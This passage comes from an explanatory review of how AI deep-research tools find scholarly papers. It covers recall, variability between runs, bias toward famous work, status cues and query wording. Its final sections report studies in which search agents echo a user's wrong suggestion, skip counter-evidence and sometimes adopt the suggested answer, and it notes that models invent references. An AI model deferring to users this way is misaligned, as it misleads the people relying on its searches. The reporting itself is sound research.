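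Perfect recall on the test set probably did not carry over to the whole collection. When Zabaleta and Lin checked a random 500 of the 36,816 records that the models had rejected, they found two relevant papers. At that rate, the models would have rejected about 150 relevant papers, compared with the 1,819 that the models and researchers identified, so recall would be about 92%. Two papers are too few for a firm estimate, but even 92% is far above the share that the *MetaSyn* reports listed. Judging records one at a time probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because Xie and colleagues also built a system that screened each title and abstract with GPT-5.4, and it kept only 49% of the relevant articles it had retrieved. The lenient voting rule probably mattered more. A user who wants a complete list can be similarly lenient by asking for every candidate, including the doubtful ones,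 before asking for a report.

### The same prompt, different papers

Most people run a search once and treat the result as what the tool can find. Romanov and Niederer (2025), in *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled*, a guide they updated in 2026, gave an identical prompt three times each to the deep-research tools of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The prompt asked for research articles on splitting a complex problem into smaller ones when instructing a language model. They compared the reference lists with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of papers two lists share by the number of different papers in the two lists together:

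$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The average overlap index between two runs was 31% for ChatGPT, 23% for Claude and 9% for Gemini. Romanov and Niederer take the ChatGPT figure to mean that roughly 70% of the references changed from run to run. That overstates the change, because each replaced paper adds a new title to the index's denominator. Two lists of 20 papers with an index of 31% share nine or ten papers, about half of each list. For Gemini, about one paper in six stayed the same.

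In the troponin test, Claude's five runs found between 37% and 74% of the 19 papers, and Gemini's found between 5% and 37%. A single run of each could have made them look equally good or made Claude look many times better. ChatGPT was steadier, with a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points across its five runs. On *TaxoBench*, o3 averaged 17.8% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points, so its published score of 20.9% came from a better run than usual. The other six tools' published scores were also above their three-run averages, but by smaller margins.

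Narrow questions seem to give more stable results. In the Cochrane test, Liu and colleagues used the Jaccard index to measure the overlap between repeated responses, counting only studies the review had included. The index was 80% for GPT-5.5, 61% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 56% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Leaving out the incorrect studies probably raised these figures, so they are not directly comparable with Romanov and Niederer's.

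Because results vary between runs, several runs together find more papers than one. In Romanov and Niederer's test, three ChatGPT runs produced 40 different papers, compared with about 20 from a single run, and three Claude runs produced 81, compared with about 38. These totals include irrelevant papers. Liu and colleagues measured recall, and found that a single response contained 39.2% of the Cochrane studies on average. All 36 responses to each question together contained 74.2%, missing 114 of the 442 studies. The difference between these percentages is only a rough measure of the gain, because the first gives each review equal weight and the second gives each study equal weight.

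Whether to repeat a search with the same tool or switch to another depends on the question. On Romanov and Niederer's open-ended request, the nine runs cited 157 papers, 136 of which were cited by only one company's tool. On the Cochrane questions, GPT-5.5's responses alone covered 303 of the 442 studies, and adding all the responses from Claude and Gemini raised the total only to 328. Romanov and Niederer suggest treating the papers that recur across runs and tools as a high-confidence set. Only three of the 157 appeared in all nine runs, so the strictest version of that set is too small to be much use. A paper may also recur because it is easy to find rather than important.

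### Are human reference lists a fair answer key?

All these scores use a list made by people as the correct answer. Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026), in *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, object that authors cite some papers for reasons other than topic. A paper may cite the software it used, a standard algorithm or a famous early model, and a search on the paper's subject shouldn't be expected to return those. Authors also overlook relevant work.

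To test the objection, the three researchers took 250 computer science papers from June 2025 and had a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, grade each cited paper from 0 to 5 for its relevance to the paper citing it. It gave 51% of the human references a grade of 3 or more. The researchers then had their own search system produce lists of the same length, and 86% to 88% of the papers on its best lists reached that grade. Authors were also 2.5 times as likely as the system to cite their own work or a direct co-author's.

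This evidence is weaker than it appears from the percentages. The search system and the judge both compared the citing paper's full text with a candidate's title and abstract, so the system chose papers by much the same test that the judge then applied. The researchers did not check the judge's grades against human ratings. The choice of threshold also matters, because 38% of the human references received a grade of 2. If that grade counted as relevant, the human share would rise to about 90%, compared with at least 96% for the best AI lists. Citing friends explains very little of the gap. Direct co-authors account for 5% of human references and 2% of the system's, and the judge rated those human references slightly more relevant than the rest. The other part of the argument, that many citations acknowledge tools and background, is more convincing.

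The same experiment gives the strongest evidence that deep research improves on simple searching. Plain keyword queries to scholarly databases found no more than about 15% of the cited papers, even in lists of 100,000 results. Sahu and colleagues had a language model read the whole paper and write varied queries, and their system then followed the references of the papers it found. Recall rose above 80%, but only in lists of 10,000 papers. The best version found 51.9% in its top 1,000 papers, at a precision of 1.9%, and 22.2% in its top 100. The last figure is close to what the *TaxoBench* tools achieved with lists that a person might read. The system also had a finished paper to work from, which a newcomer with only a question would not have. Two existing research tools that received just the abstract, PaSa and Ai2's ScholarQA, found 27.8% and 31.0% in their top 1,000. Following references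 brings most of the literature within reach, but it is still difficult to get the right papers into the first hundred results.

The objection applies most strongly to *TaxoBench*'s precision scores. A survey on a crowded subject leaves out many sound papers, and a tool gets no credit for listing them. Nor does it get credit for papers published after the survey, although a user would want them. When Xie and colleagues removed articles that were newer than each meta-analysis's own search, precision in the top 20 rose from 34.0% to 43.9% and recall from 53.5% to 66.4%. Qwen3.8-Max's precision of 8% therefore probably understates how many of its 171 papers were worth having.

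Irrelevant citations are a weaker explanation for the low recall scores on *TaxoBench*. If only 51% of the surveys' papers were relevant, as the judge found for ordinary reference lists, and every paper o3 found was among them, its recall would rise from 20.9% to about 41%. It would still miss most of the relevant papers. Even 41% is a generous estimate, because the answer key contains only papers that the survey authors had placed in a category of the subject, which should exclude most citations to software and general background.

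Systematic reviews leave much less room to cite studies for other reasons, since every included study has to meet the written criteria. Their lists can still be incomplete or differ from a tool's for harmless reasons. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes an AI system that found five of the seven studies in a human meta-analysis, a recall of 71.4%, and added three others. One of the three had appeared after the human search ended, and another was a preprint on a site that the human reviewers had not searched. After allowing for such differences, the team put recall at 85.7% and precision at 87.5%. Scores based on such a short list of studies can be fragile, because finding or missing one of the seven changes recall by 14 points.

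Correcting for studies that the human reviewers missed makes little difference in larger comparisons. Lau and Golder's average recall of 39.5% for Elicit already includes credit for 11 such eligible studies, and without that credit it would have been about 36%. In the Cochrane test, 38% of the studies that the chatbots named were ones the reviewers had not included. Some of these may well have been useful, because the chatbots were asked broader questions than the reviews' criteria covered. That casts doubt on the precision figures, but studies that met the stricter criteria were still relevant to the broader questions, and the chatbots missed many of them. ChatGPT's 47.8% on dental implants is also a valid measure of that one run, because the prompt contained the human reviewers' inclusion rules.

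The troponin scores fall in between. Each of the 19 papers had supplied a measurement, so none was included only as a courtesy. But with a limit of 20 papers, a tool that chose a paper with a different, equally valid measurement could use up a place that one of the 19 would have filled.

Incomplete lists of relevant studies can also make a tool look better than it is. Lau and Golder calculated the 94.5% recall of the human searches by counting only studies that the reviewers or Elicit had found. If both missed any relevant studies, the true recall of each is lower than its reported score.

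## Which papers the tools favour

The tools usually find only part of a field's literature, so it matters whether they favour some kinds of paper, such as famous ones. Such a preference can come from the model's memory, the index's ranking, or the details shown beside each paper. A model recalls a much-cited paper more easily than an obscure one because the title usually appears many times in its training data, repeated by every paper that cites it. An index may rank some kinds of paper higher, which makes a tool more likely to open them. Search results also tend to show authors, institutions, journals and citation counts, which a model may treat as signs of quality. These problems need different remedies. Web search makes a model depend less on its memory but more on the index, and hiding citation counts changes neither.

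### What models cite from memory

Early studies asked models to name papers without searching. According to Jiangen He's *Who Gets Cited?* (2026), Algaba and colleagues found in 2025 that the models' lists favoured highly cited and recent papers, prestigious venues and short titles. Sociologists call this kind of pattern, in which already well-known work attracts still more recognition, the Matthew effect.

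Another early study, *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025), supports this finding less than its abstract suggests. Tian, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude and the Chinese model GLM for 50 papers in each of four areas of AI, and compared the answers with lists of important papers. The abstract reports a preference for highly cited work, but in the results the papers the models suggested had fewer citations on average than those on the lists. The comparison was also a poor test, because the team had used citation counts to draw up the lists.

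Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a much closer comparison in *Citing Less Critically*. They took 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on language technology and removed each sentence that contained a citation. Six models then filled the gaps from memory. The team gave each model the paper's title, the section heading, the sentences before and after the gap, and the number of works originally cited there. They could then make more than 130,000 comparisons between a model's choice and the human choice at the same point in the text. The models included GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, both since superseded.

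The models chose works with up to 4.5 times as many citations as the works people chose for the same purpose. The gap was widest when a work was cited to support a claim. It was much smaller when a work was cited to criticise it or contrast it with the citing paper, and two of the six models chose less-cited works than people did for this purpose. All six, however, chose critical and contrasting citations that were 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the ones people chose.

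The comparison covers only references that matched a record in a bibliographic database. Only 40% to 82% of the models' references did, partly because the models invented or garbled many of the others. A model is more likely to get a famous title right, so this filter probably inflates the popularity of its choices. But the filter is unlikely to be the main explanation for the popularity gap, because DeepSeek had both the highest match rate and the largest gap.

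For someone mapping a field, the kind of citation may matter more than how popular the cited work is. Contrast or criticism accounted for 19% of people's citations and 11% to 17% of the models'. When a model replaced a person's critical citation, the replacement was also critical only 35% to 51% of the time. The models tended to lose references to competing methods and contrary findings, which show a newcomer where researchers disagree. Giving GPT-5.1 live web search made almost no difference to this tendency.

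### Novel and disruptive papers

Search gives a tool access to papers that its model cannot recall, but it still has to identify the important ones. In *SciNet*, Shao, Xu and Li (2026) argue that current tools rely mainly on matching keywords or meaning. Such a match shows that a paper is on topic, but not whether it changed the field. To test this, they asked eight systems questions such as which papers on diffusion language models are the most novel, and compared the answers with rankings calculated from citation data.

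Their measure of novelty looks at pairs of works in a paper's reference list. If other papers in the discipline rarely cite two works together, the pair counts as unusual, and a paper with very unusual pairs counts as novel. Their measure of disruption looks at later papers instead:

$$D = \frac{N_i - N_j}{N_i + N_j}$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, and $N_j$ is the number that cite both. If 80 later papers cite the paper but none of its references and 20 cite both, $D$ is 0.6. A high score suggests that the paper replaced earlier work, and a negative score suggests that it built on it.

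For each subfield, the team listed the 50 highest-scoring papers on each measure and let every system return 50 papers. OpenAI's o3-deep-research had the best recall for novel papers, at 1.47%, and o4-mini-deep-research had the best for disruptive papers, at 4.71%. On average, they found fewer than one of the 50 most novel papers and between two and three of the 50 most disruptive, respectively.

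These scores are a good reason not to trust a tool's list of a field's most original papers, but they are weaker evidence that the tools favour conventional ones. Shao and colleagues divided 269 million papers among 2,640 subfields, or about 100,000 papers each, so a random list of 50 would typically include only about 0.05% of the targets. The deep-research tools did far better. The team also ranked every returned paper by percentile for novelty and disruption. On what appears to be a ten-point scale, o3's papers averaged about 7 on both measures, so they were more original than most. The two systems that only matched text by meaning averaged about 4. The targets were also very hard to identify, because a paper's place in the top 50 depends on citation patterns that cannot be seen in its text.

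Newer models still have trouble judging what is important. The research group Epoch AI tested six of them on tasks from its own work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the tasks as regular work, such as planning research projects and graphic design. They were not literature searches, but a model that cannot identify the most important results in a piece of research will probably also have difficulty identifying the most important papers in a field.

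### Status cues beside a paper

*Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested how status affects recommendations by changing the details shown beside a paper while keeping its title and abstract the same. The researchers wrote 250 questions on 25 computer science topics. For each question, they gave a model ten papers and had it recommend one. Each abstract appeared with the paper's venue, year and citation count, and its authors' names, institutions and h-indices (a researcher with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each).

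The team ran every question with the true details and with two altered versions. In the swap, they exchanged the details of high-status and low-status papers. For example, one paper on sentiment analysis had 767 citations, a leading conference as its venue and an author with an h-index of 167. The team swapped these details with those of a paper that had 60 citations, a lesser-known venue and a top h-index of 7. In the boost, they gave middling papers elite venues and institutions, h-indices of 50 to 80, and three to five times their real citation counts. Eight models answered every version under three instructions, which gave almost 18,000 recommendations.

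The swap changed 39.2% of the recommendations and the boost changed 21.7%. The last column of the table shows how often a model picked the boosted papers, where 1.00 is the rate expected by chance.

| Model | Changed by swap | Changed by boost | Picks of boosted papers, relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.4% | 12.4% | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.8% | 11.6% | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 26.9% | 15.5% | 0.97 |
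| Gemma 2 9B | 33.2% | 14.0% | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 41.9% | 35.4% | 1.14 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.7% | 22.0% | 1.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.6% | 28.8% | 1.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.2% | 35.2% | 1.10 |

Some of these changes must be due to chance, because the models ran on their default settings, which usually produce some random variation. The team did not repeat the original version to see how many recommendations would have changed anyway. But chance should affect the swap and the boost about equally, so it can't explain much more than the lower of the two figures. For the three commercial models at the top of the table, the swap itself must therefore have caused roughly 10 to 13 percentage points of the change.

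The direction of the changes is less clear. Papers from the highest status group made up 30% of the candidates but received 52.1% of all recommendations when shown with their true details, and 32.5% without them. Random variation would not have lowered their share so consistently, so status must have been helping them. But when the swap changed a recommendation, the new choice had the higher authority score only 40.9% of the time. The three commercial models also picked boosted papers slightly less often than chance. The small open models seem to have followed prestige, at least in part. The evidence shows that the details affect the commercial models' choices, but not that they reliably pull those choices towards famous work.

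Jinadu and colleagues also measured which details mattered most, using three of the small models and sets of ten entries with identical titles and abstracts. Venue had the strongest influence, followed by the authors' h-indices and then the citation count, while institution had almost no influence.

Telling the models to ignore status helped only when the instruction was emphatic. With a neutral instruction, the swap changed 44.2% of recommendations. A mild instruction to disregard fame, institution, h-index and citations lowered this to 41.9%, a difference that could be chance, and the figure rose by 3.9 points for the three commercial models as a group. A stronger instruction mentioned venue, the most influential detail, which the mild one had omitted, and told the models to judge only the abstract. It lowered the figure to 31.4% and helped all eight models, but had almost no effect on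 the boost.

The instructions changed the models' explanations much more than their choices. Under the strong instruction, the share of explanations that mentioned status fell from 31.6% to 7.6%. So even when an explanation cites only method and relevance, status may still have influenced the choice. Removing status details before the model sees the papers is more reliable than asking it to ignore them.

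Authors' names alone can also affect which papers a model selects. Jiangen He gave four older models real reference lists with invented author names and varied only whether the names were male or female. GPT-4o selected papers with male names more often when one gender outnumbered the other, but none of the models showed a significant difference when the numbers were equal.

### The same favourites with the cues hidden

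Models still favour some papers over others when the status details are removed. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues tested eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 120 real papers about knowledge distillation, a technique for training a small model to imitate a larger one. They kept the titles and abstracts but invented the authors, shuffled the years, and hid the venues and citation counts. For each of 120 writing tasks, a model saw 30 random papers from the set and could cite at most ten.

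The 12 most-cited papers received between 23.3% and 30.2% of the citations, depending on the model. If the models had chosen at random, the figure would have been 15.6%. This is more than an even share of 10% because some papers would be cited more than others by chance. Each paper came up about 30 times, yet every model left between 2 and 20 papers uncited.

The models also largely favoured the same papers. The average correlation between two models' preferences was 0.65, and it was almost as high for models from different companies as for models from the same one. Alemohammad and colleagues call this citation monoculture. Combining the eleven models with equal weight still left 72% of the excess overlap between reference lists. The best combination left 55%, only slightly better than the 60% left by the most even-handed model on its own.

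In Romanov and Niederer's test, by contrast, different companies' deep-research tools cited mostly different papers. Those tools ran their own searches, whereas these models chose from the same 30 papers. Much of the variety a user gets by switching products may therefore come from which papers each product retrieves, and less from how it chooses among them.

The preference follows the content of the abstracts. When the team moved each title and abstract to another paper's record, GPT-5 mini's preference moved with the text, and it persisted after thorough rewording. The models tended to favour papers about the core method over papers that applied it. "Distilling Knowledge by Mimicking Features" was a favourite, while a paper on 3D object detection did badly. The models may have learned researchers' citation habits in training, or they may have converged on similar criteria for a citable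 paper, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Eight human experts did part of the same task and showed no such concentration. Their 12 most-cited papers received 18.9% of the citations, compared with 18.7% expected by chance on that smaller set. This doesn't mean that the experts chose better. One person completed 41 of the 53 human tasks, and the experts' choices in one half of the tasks did not predict their choices in the other half. A consistent preference for core papers may suit a short introduction to a technique, but it does more harm in a map of the whole field, which should include the applications.

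In trial runs without the ten-citation limit, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no measurable favouritism. Asking for a long list therefore gives the less favoured papers a better chance than asking for the ten best.

### What authors end up citing

Even if models favour famous papers, the largest study of the question found that researchers who use them cite less prominent work. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They looked for signs of AI-assisted writing in the abstracts and compared authors' references before and after the first such sign with those of similar authors who showed none. After adopting a language model, authors were 11.9% more likely to cite books. The works they cited were about four and a half months younger and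 had 2.3% less citation impact.

Kusumegi and colleagues also studied what people read, using 246 million views and downloads of preprints. After Microsoft added an AI chat function to its Bing search engine in February 2023, visitors who arrived from Bing opened books 26.3% more often relative to visitors from Google. They also opened slightly newer papers with fewer citations.

These differences are small, and the study does not establish that language models caused them. A text detector can detect whether authors used a model to polish their prose, but not whether they used one to find papers. The references may also have lower citation impact partly because they are newer and have had less time to collect citations. All the data predate deep-research tools, but more recent evidence also points to greater breadth. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) reports that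 AI-assisted papers cite more works, on a wider range of topics, than other papers of the same period. It also notes that some of the extra references may be only loosely connected to the argument.

The findings seem to conflict mostly because the studies measured different things. Liu, Chen and colleagues measured which papers a model names from memory, and found a strong lean towards famous work. The Bing data reflect what a search product shows people, and those results leaned slightly away from famous work, at least compared with Google's. Kusumegi and colleagues' citation data show what authors kept after adding their own knowledge and discarding suggestions they did not want. Authors already know the famous papers, so the unfamiliar suggestions are the useful ones. A newcomer can't filter a list this way and is more exposed to the tool's bias.

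Whether the tools seem to favour newer or older papers also depends on what their suggestions are compared with. Tian and colleagues compared the models' suggestions with lists of a field's most important papers, which include old classics, so the suggestions looked recent. Liu, Chen and colleagues used the references in 2025 conference papers, and most of those references were only a few years old, so the models' choices looked dated. In the Spanish-plume search, the tools found more of the newer articles partly because they could not access many of the older ones.

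Individual authors can also broaden their reading while a field as a whole narrows. In Liu, Chen and colleagues' data, human authors gave 7% to 10% of their citations to themselves or direct collaborators, while the models gave the same people no more than 1.6%. If 100 researchers each replaced two references to close colleagues with the same two papers suggested by a model, each researcher would cite work from further afield, but those two papers would gain 100 citations each and up to 200 other papers would lose one each.

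Kusumegi and colleagues' averages cannot show this effect because they describe the typical reference list, not how similar the lists are. The monoculture experiment makes it plausible, but only for one topic and a fixed set of papers. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports that across 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025, the range of ideas contracted after ChatGPT's release and claims of no effect became much rarer. That fits a narrowing of the whole literature, but the timing alone does not show that language models caused it, and the finding concerns the range of ideas, not the range of citations.

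## How wording changes what is searched for and read

Both the user's request and the tool can bias a search. A user may suggest an answer openly ("I think air purifiers help, can you check?") or include a presupposition, a claim the question takes for granted, as in "Why do air purifiers improve test scores?" Either wording can bias the tool's queries and its selection of what to read.

### People search for what they already believe

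Most people who write slanted requests don't mean to. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, ran 21 studies with 9,906 participants. People chose search terms that fitted their beliefs, and search engines returned results that fitted those terms, which gave people little reason to change their minds.

In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs on topics such as caffeine and nuclear energy, then wrote a search term to learn more. Depending on the topic, between 9% and 34% of the terms favored one side. The direction of the terms correlated weakly with people's beliefs (0.13 to 0.24). In another study, participants wrote a search term about a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure of. The correlation between the direction of the term and the participant's belief was 0.34, yet only 8% said they had chosen their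 term to confirm what they believed.

Leung and Urminsky tested whether search terms affect beliefs by randomly assigning people to opposite Google searches, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the two groups' beliefs differed in the direction of the assigned search on all six topics, by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations. The difference disappeared when the researchers secretly showed everyone the same results, so it was caused by the results rather than the typing of a leaning phrase. Answers from GPT-3.5, a model long out of date, also shifted readers' beliefs in the direction of the request, even though the answers acknowledged the opposing view.

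The assigned searches were more one-sided than most searches people write themselves. When 751 people wrote their own search terms about caffeine, the slant of their terms accounted for only about 7% of the link between their beliefs before and after the search, so people mostly kept their beliefs for other reasons.

Asking people to correct for the effect themselves had limited success. Doing a second search did not help in a small study of 130 people. The gap between the two groups shrank by about half when people first imagined how the opposite search might have changed their beliefs. Broader results also shifted beliefs, and users found them just as relevant and useful. An AI tool can broaden a search by rewriting the request. Leung and Urminsky saw Bing's GPT-4 search change "nuclear energy is good" to "nuclear energy pros and cons", but it didn't do this consistently, and the effect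 still appeared in searches about caffeine.

### Matching words and matching meaning

A keyword search raises a document's score for each query word it contains. BM25, a standard ranking formula, also gives rare words more weight. For the query "evidence that air purifiers improve test scores", the word "improve" raises the score of a paper that contains it, but not of one that reports "no difference in attainment".

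Semantic search instead uses an embedding model to turn the query and each document into a vector, a list of numbers, and ranks the documents by how similar their vectors are to the query's. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

Here $q$ is the query's vector and $d$ is the document's. The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way.

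Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, most with no obvious meaning, but a toy example with two is enough to show the effect. Suppose the first number measures how much a text is about air purifiers, and the second is positive if the text reports that something works and negative if it reports that it doesn't. The neutral question "Do air purifiers work?" is then (1, 0), and the leaning query "evidence that air purifiers work" is (1, 0.5).

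| Document | Vector | Cosine with neutral question | Cosine with leaning query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial in which purifiers raised scores | (1, 0.5) | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Trial in which purifiers made no difference | (1, −0.5) | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Study in which better ventilation raised scores | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.95 |

For the leaning query and the trial that found no difference, the calculation is:

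$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-0.5)}{\sqrt{1.25} \times \sqrt{1.25}} = \frac{0.75}{1.25} = 0.60$$

A tool that opens the top two documents would read both purifier trials after the neutral question. After the leaning query, it would read the favourable trial and the ventilation study, which is about something else, and miss the trial that found no difference.

Real embeddings separate topic from conclusion less neatly than this. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) explains that shared words strongly affect the vectors, so an unwanted document that repeats many of the query's words can land too close to it. "Air purifiers do not improve test scores" shares almost every word with the claim it denies, so a query that leans towards the claim may still retrieve it. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) calls the preference for documents that repeat the query's wording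 "literal bias".

The effect is smaller in practice than in the toy example. Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, searched about 17,000 news articles, split evenly between left- and right-leaning on each story. They had GPT-5 mini write 3,723 pairs of queries, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, about the same aspect of the same story. In one pair, the left-leaning query asked whether a higher minimum wage was a fair way to reduce inequality, and the right-leaning one asked whether it spread job losses unfairly. BM25 and all five embedding models returned more articles from the query's own side. With BM25 and OpenAI's embedding model, the difference was equivalent to one swap in every four or five pairs, where a swap replaces one article in the top ten with one from the other side. With the other four models, it was one swap in every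 seven to nine pairs.

Most of the difference remained after controlling for one-sided vocabulary, so the embedding models were responding to more than individual words. The texts were news articles, and nobody knows whether scientific abstracts, which use more neutral language, would show a similar difference. But a deep-research tool may run dozens of searches for one report, and a small bias in each could add up.

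Wording can also affect search results when it doesn't suggest an answer. Tang and colleagues found that all six search methods ranked the correct doctor's reply lower when a medical question was in African American Language than in mainstream English. The paired test used automatically rewritten questions, which may have exaggerated the difference, but real patients' questions showed a gap in the same direction.

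### When the search model expects an answer

Removing a suggested answer from a question does not remove any bias in the search model toward a particular answer. Embedding models start out as language models, which learn many facts in training. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, November 2026) reported that these facts affect which passages a search ranks highest.

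They used simple factual questions, such as "Who is a sibling of George Washington?" For each question, they wrote two one-sentence passages that were identical except for the answer. One contained the standard answer, $o^+$, and the other a different answer of the same type, $o^-$. Before showing a model either passage, they measured how much more strongly it expected the standard answer:

$$x = \log p(o^+) - \log p(o^-)$$

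Here $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each answer. They then compared $x$ with the gap between the two passages' search scores, using 1,000 examples for each of eight embedding models. The correlation was positive in every model, ranging from 0.21 for the older DPR to 0.52 for Qwen3-Embedding-4B. Models tended to give a passage a higher search score when they gave the answer it contained a higher probability.

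A harder test used two passages, one of which answered the question but did not give the expected answer. The other contained the expected answer but described a different relationship, so it did not answer the question. The correlations were weaker, from 0.13 to 0.30, but again positive for all eight models.

Favouring the standard answer could be an advantage if the alternative is false, and the passages in these tests were not necessarily true. Avigad and colleagues therefore also used questions with several correct answers, and the models still favoured the answers they had already learned. The researchers suggest that a search for treatments for a medical condition could similarly favour the most popular one. This would reinforce the preference for famous papers, even if the user's question was neutral.

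The size of the bias in a real literature search is still unknown. The passages were single sentences built from templates, the answers were single tokens (usually one word), and the team used only examples in which the model already favoured the standard answer.

### Where searches go wrong after a mistaken suggestion

An AI agent writes its own search queries, so it can repeat a user's suggestion, ignore it or look for evidence against it. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (November 2026) recorded what agents did at each stage of a search, using ten models and 1,000 small fictional worlds, each with its own collection of documents. Because the names and facts were invented, the models could not rely on what they remembered from training.

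In one world, the question was who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three documents supported the correct author, Dagny Vantiel, three supported the wrong one, Maren Corvane, and the rest were unrelated. The evidence favoured Vantiel because firsthand records from the time supported her, while only later records supported Corvane. The agent could search by keyword, which returned up to three documents with a snippet of each, or open a document in full. It could use these tools eight times in total.

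Xiao and Yu tested each model on 200 such worlds, once with the question alone and once with the user adding a wrong suggestion, such as "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure", and asking the model to check. They recorded whether the search returned any counter-evidence (documents that oppose the user's suggested answer), whether the model opened any, and whether its final answer was correct.

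The first three columns of figures in the table show how many percentage points each rate fell when the user made the wrong suggestion. A minus sign means a slight rise. The last column shows how often a model still gave the suggested answer after opening counter-evidence.

| Model | Correct answers | Counter-evidence returned | Counter-evidence opened | Suggested answer given after opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
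| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | 0% |

Xiao and Yu detected no loss of accuracy for Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. They left out the tenth model, Claude Fable 5, because it gave too many empty responses. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

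When the prompt suggested a wrong answer, the two GPT-5.6 models mostly failed to find the counter-evidence. Luna's searches returned some in 76% of runs without a suggestion, but in only 20.5% with the wrong one. Luna opened it every time it appeared, and Sol never gave the suggested answer after opening it. The wording of the queries helps explain the failure, as the share of Luna's queries that contained the suggested name rose from 14% to 79%. The search returned only three documents at a time, so one query with "Maren Corvane" in it could fill the page with documents that supported Corvane.

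With the suggestion, Qwen3-Next's searches still returned counter-evidence in 66% of runs, but the model opened any of it in only 25.5%, down from 58% without the suggestion.

Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 usually opened the counter-evidence but still often answered wrongly. GLM-5 gave the suggested answer in 25% of the runs in which it had opened counter-evidence, compared with 1% when the user had suggested nothing. For MiniMax, the figures were 45% and 23%, so the suggestion explains only part of its errors. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) makes a related distinction between bias in how a model judges the evidence it is given and bias in how it chooses which evidence to test. According to its review of earlier work, most research on confirmation bias in language models has examined only how they judge evidence they are given.

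Some of these failures are easier to detect than others. The search history may show that every query contains the suggested answer, and the list of opened sources may show that the tool skipped the opposing papers. If the tool opened those papers but still reached the wrong conclusion, the user has to read them to detect the error.

When the user's suggestion was correct, accuracy rose by between 2 and 30.5 points, depending on the model. A model that treats the user's belief as evidence will gain accuracy when the user is right and lose it when the user is wrong. The experiment can't distinguish this kind of trust from sycophancy or a one-sided search. When the models had to state their own hypothesis before searching, accuracy changed much less, and only GLM-5 showed a detectable change, improving by 9.5 points. But these hypotheses were not always wrong, so the comparison can't show that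 models trust their own ideas less than a user's.

The losses of more than 40 points are also a poor guide to searches for papers. A typical document was 17 or 18 words long, each world held only 19 to 29 documents, and a snippet could reveal the answer. Repeating the suggested name in a keyword search hurt the results because the documents supporting each candidate used different vocabulary. By contrast, a research paper that disputes a claim normally names it, so a query containing the claim can find papers on both sides. Repeating the name also doesn't prove that a model preferred the suggested answer. The user had asked the model to check whether Maren Corvane was the author, so searching for her name was an obvious way to start. Xiao and Yu acknowledge that they cannot distinguish this repetition from a preference for confirming evidence.

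### The order of the results

A query that leans toward one answer can also move documents supporting that answer to the top of the results page, which matters because agents often open only a few. Xiao and Yu tested the effect of result order separately, without any suggestion from the user. The first page always contained one document supporting the wrong answer, one supporting the right answer and one neutral document. Paired runs differed only in whether the document supporting the wrong answer or the one supporting the right answer came first. The agent could make three tool calls, enough to search once and open two documents.

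Putting the wrong document first raised the share of wrong answers in all nine models with reliable data. The increase ranged from 7.6 points for GLM-5 to 66 for MiniMax, and was 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 26 for Opus 5, which had resisted the user's wrong suggestions. GLM-5 declined to choose an answer in 89% of runs, so its small increase doesn't mean that it judged the documents well.

With the wrong document first, Opus 5 gave the wrong answer only when it had not opened a document supporting the right one. It opened such a document in 58 of 200 runs, and it answered wrongly in 43% of the other 142. MiniMax gave the wrong answer 66% of the time even after opening the right document. When the prompt contained all the evidence in full, order made a detectable difference only for Qwen3-Next. This suggests that order matters less when a user supplies the papers, although those runs also differed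 in other ways.

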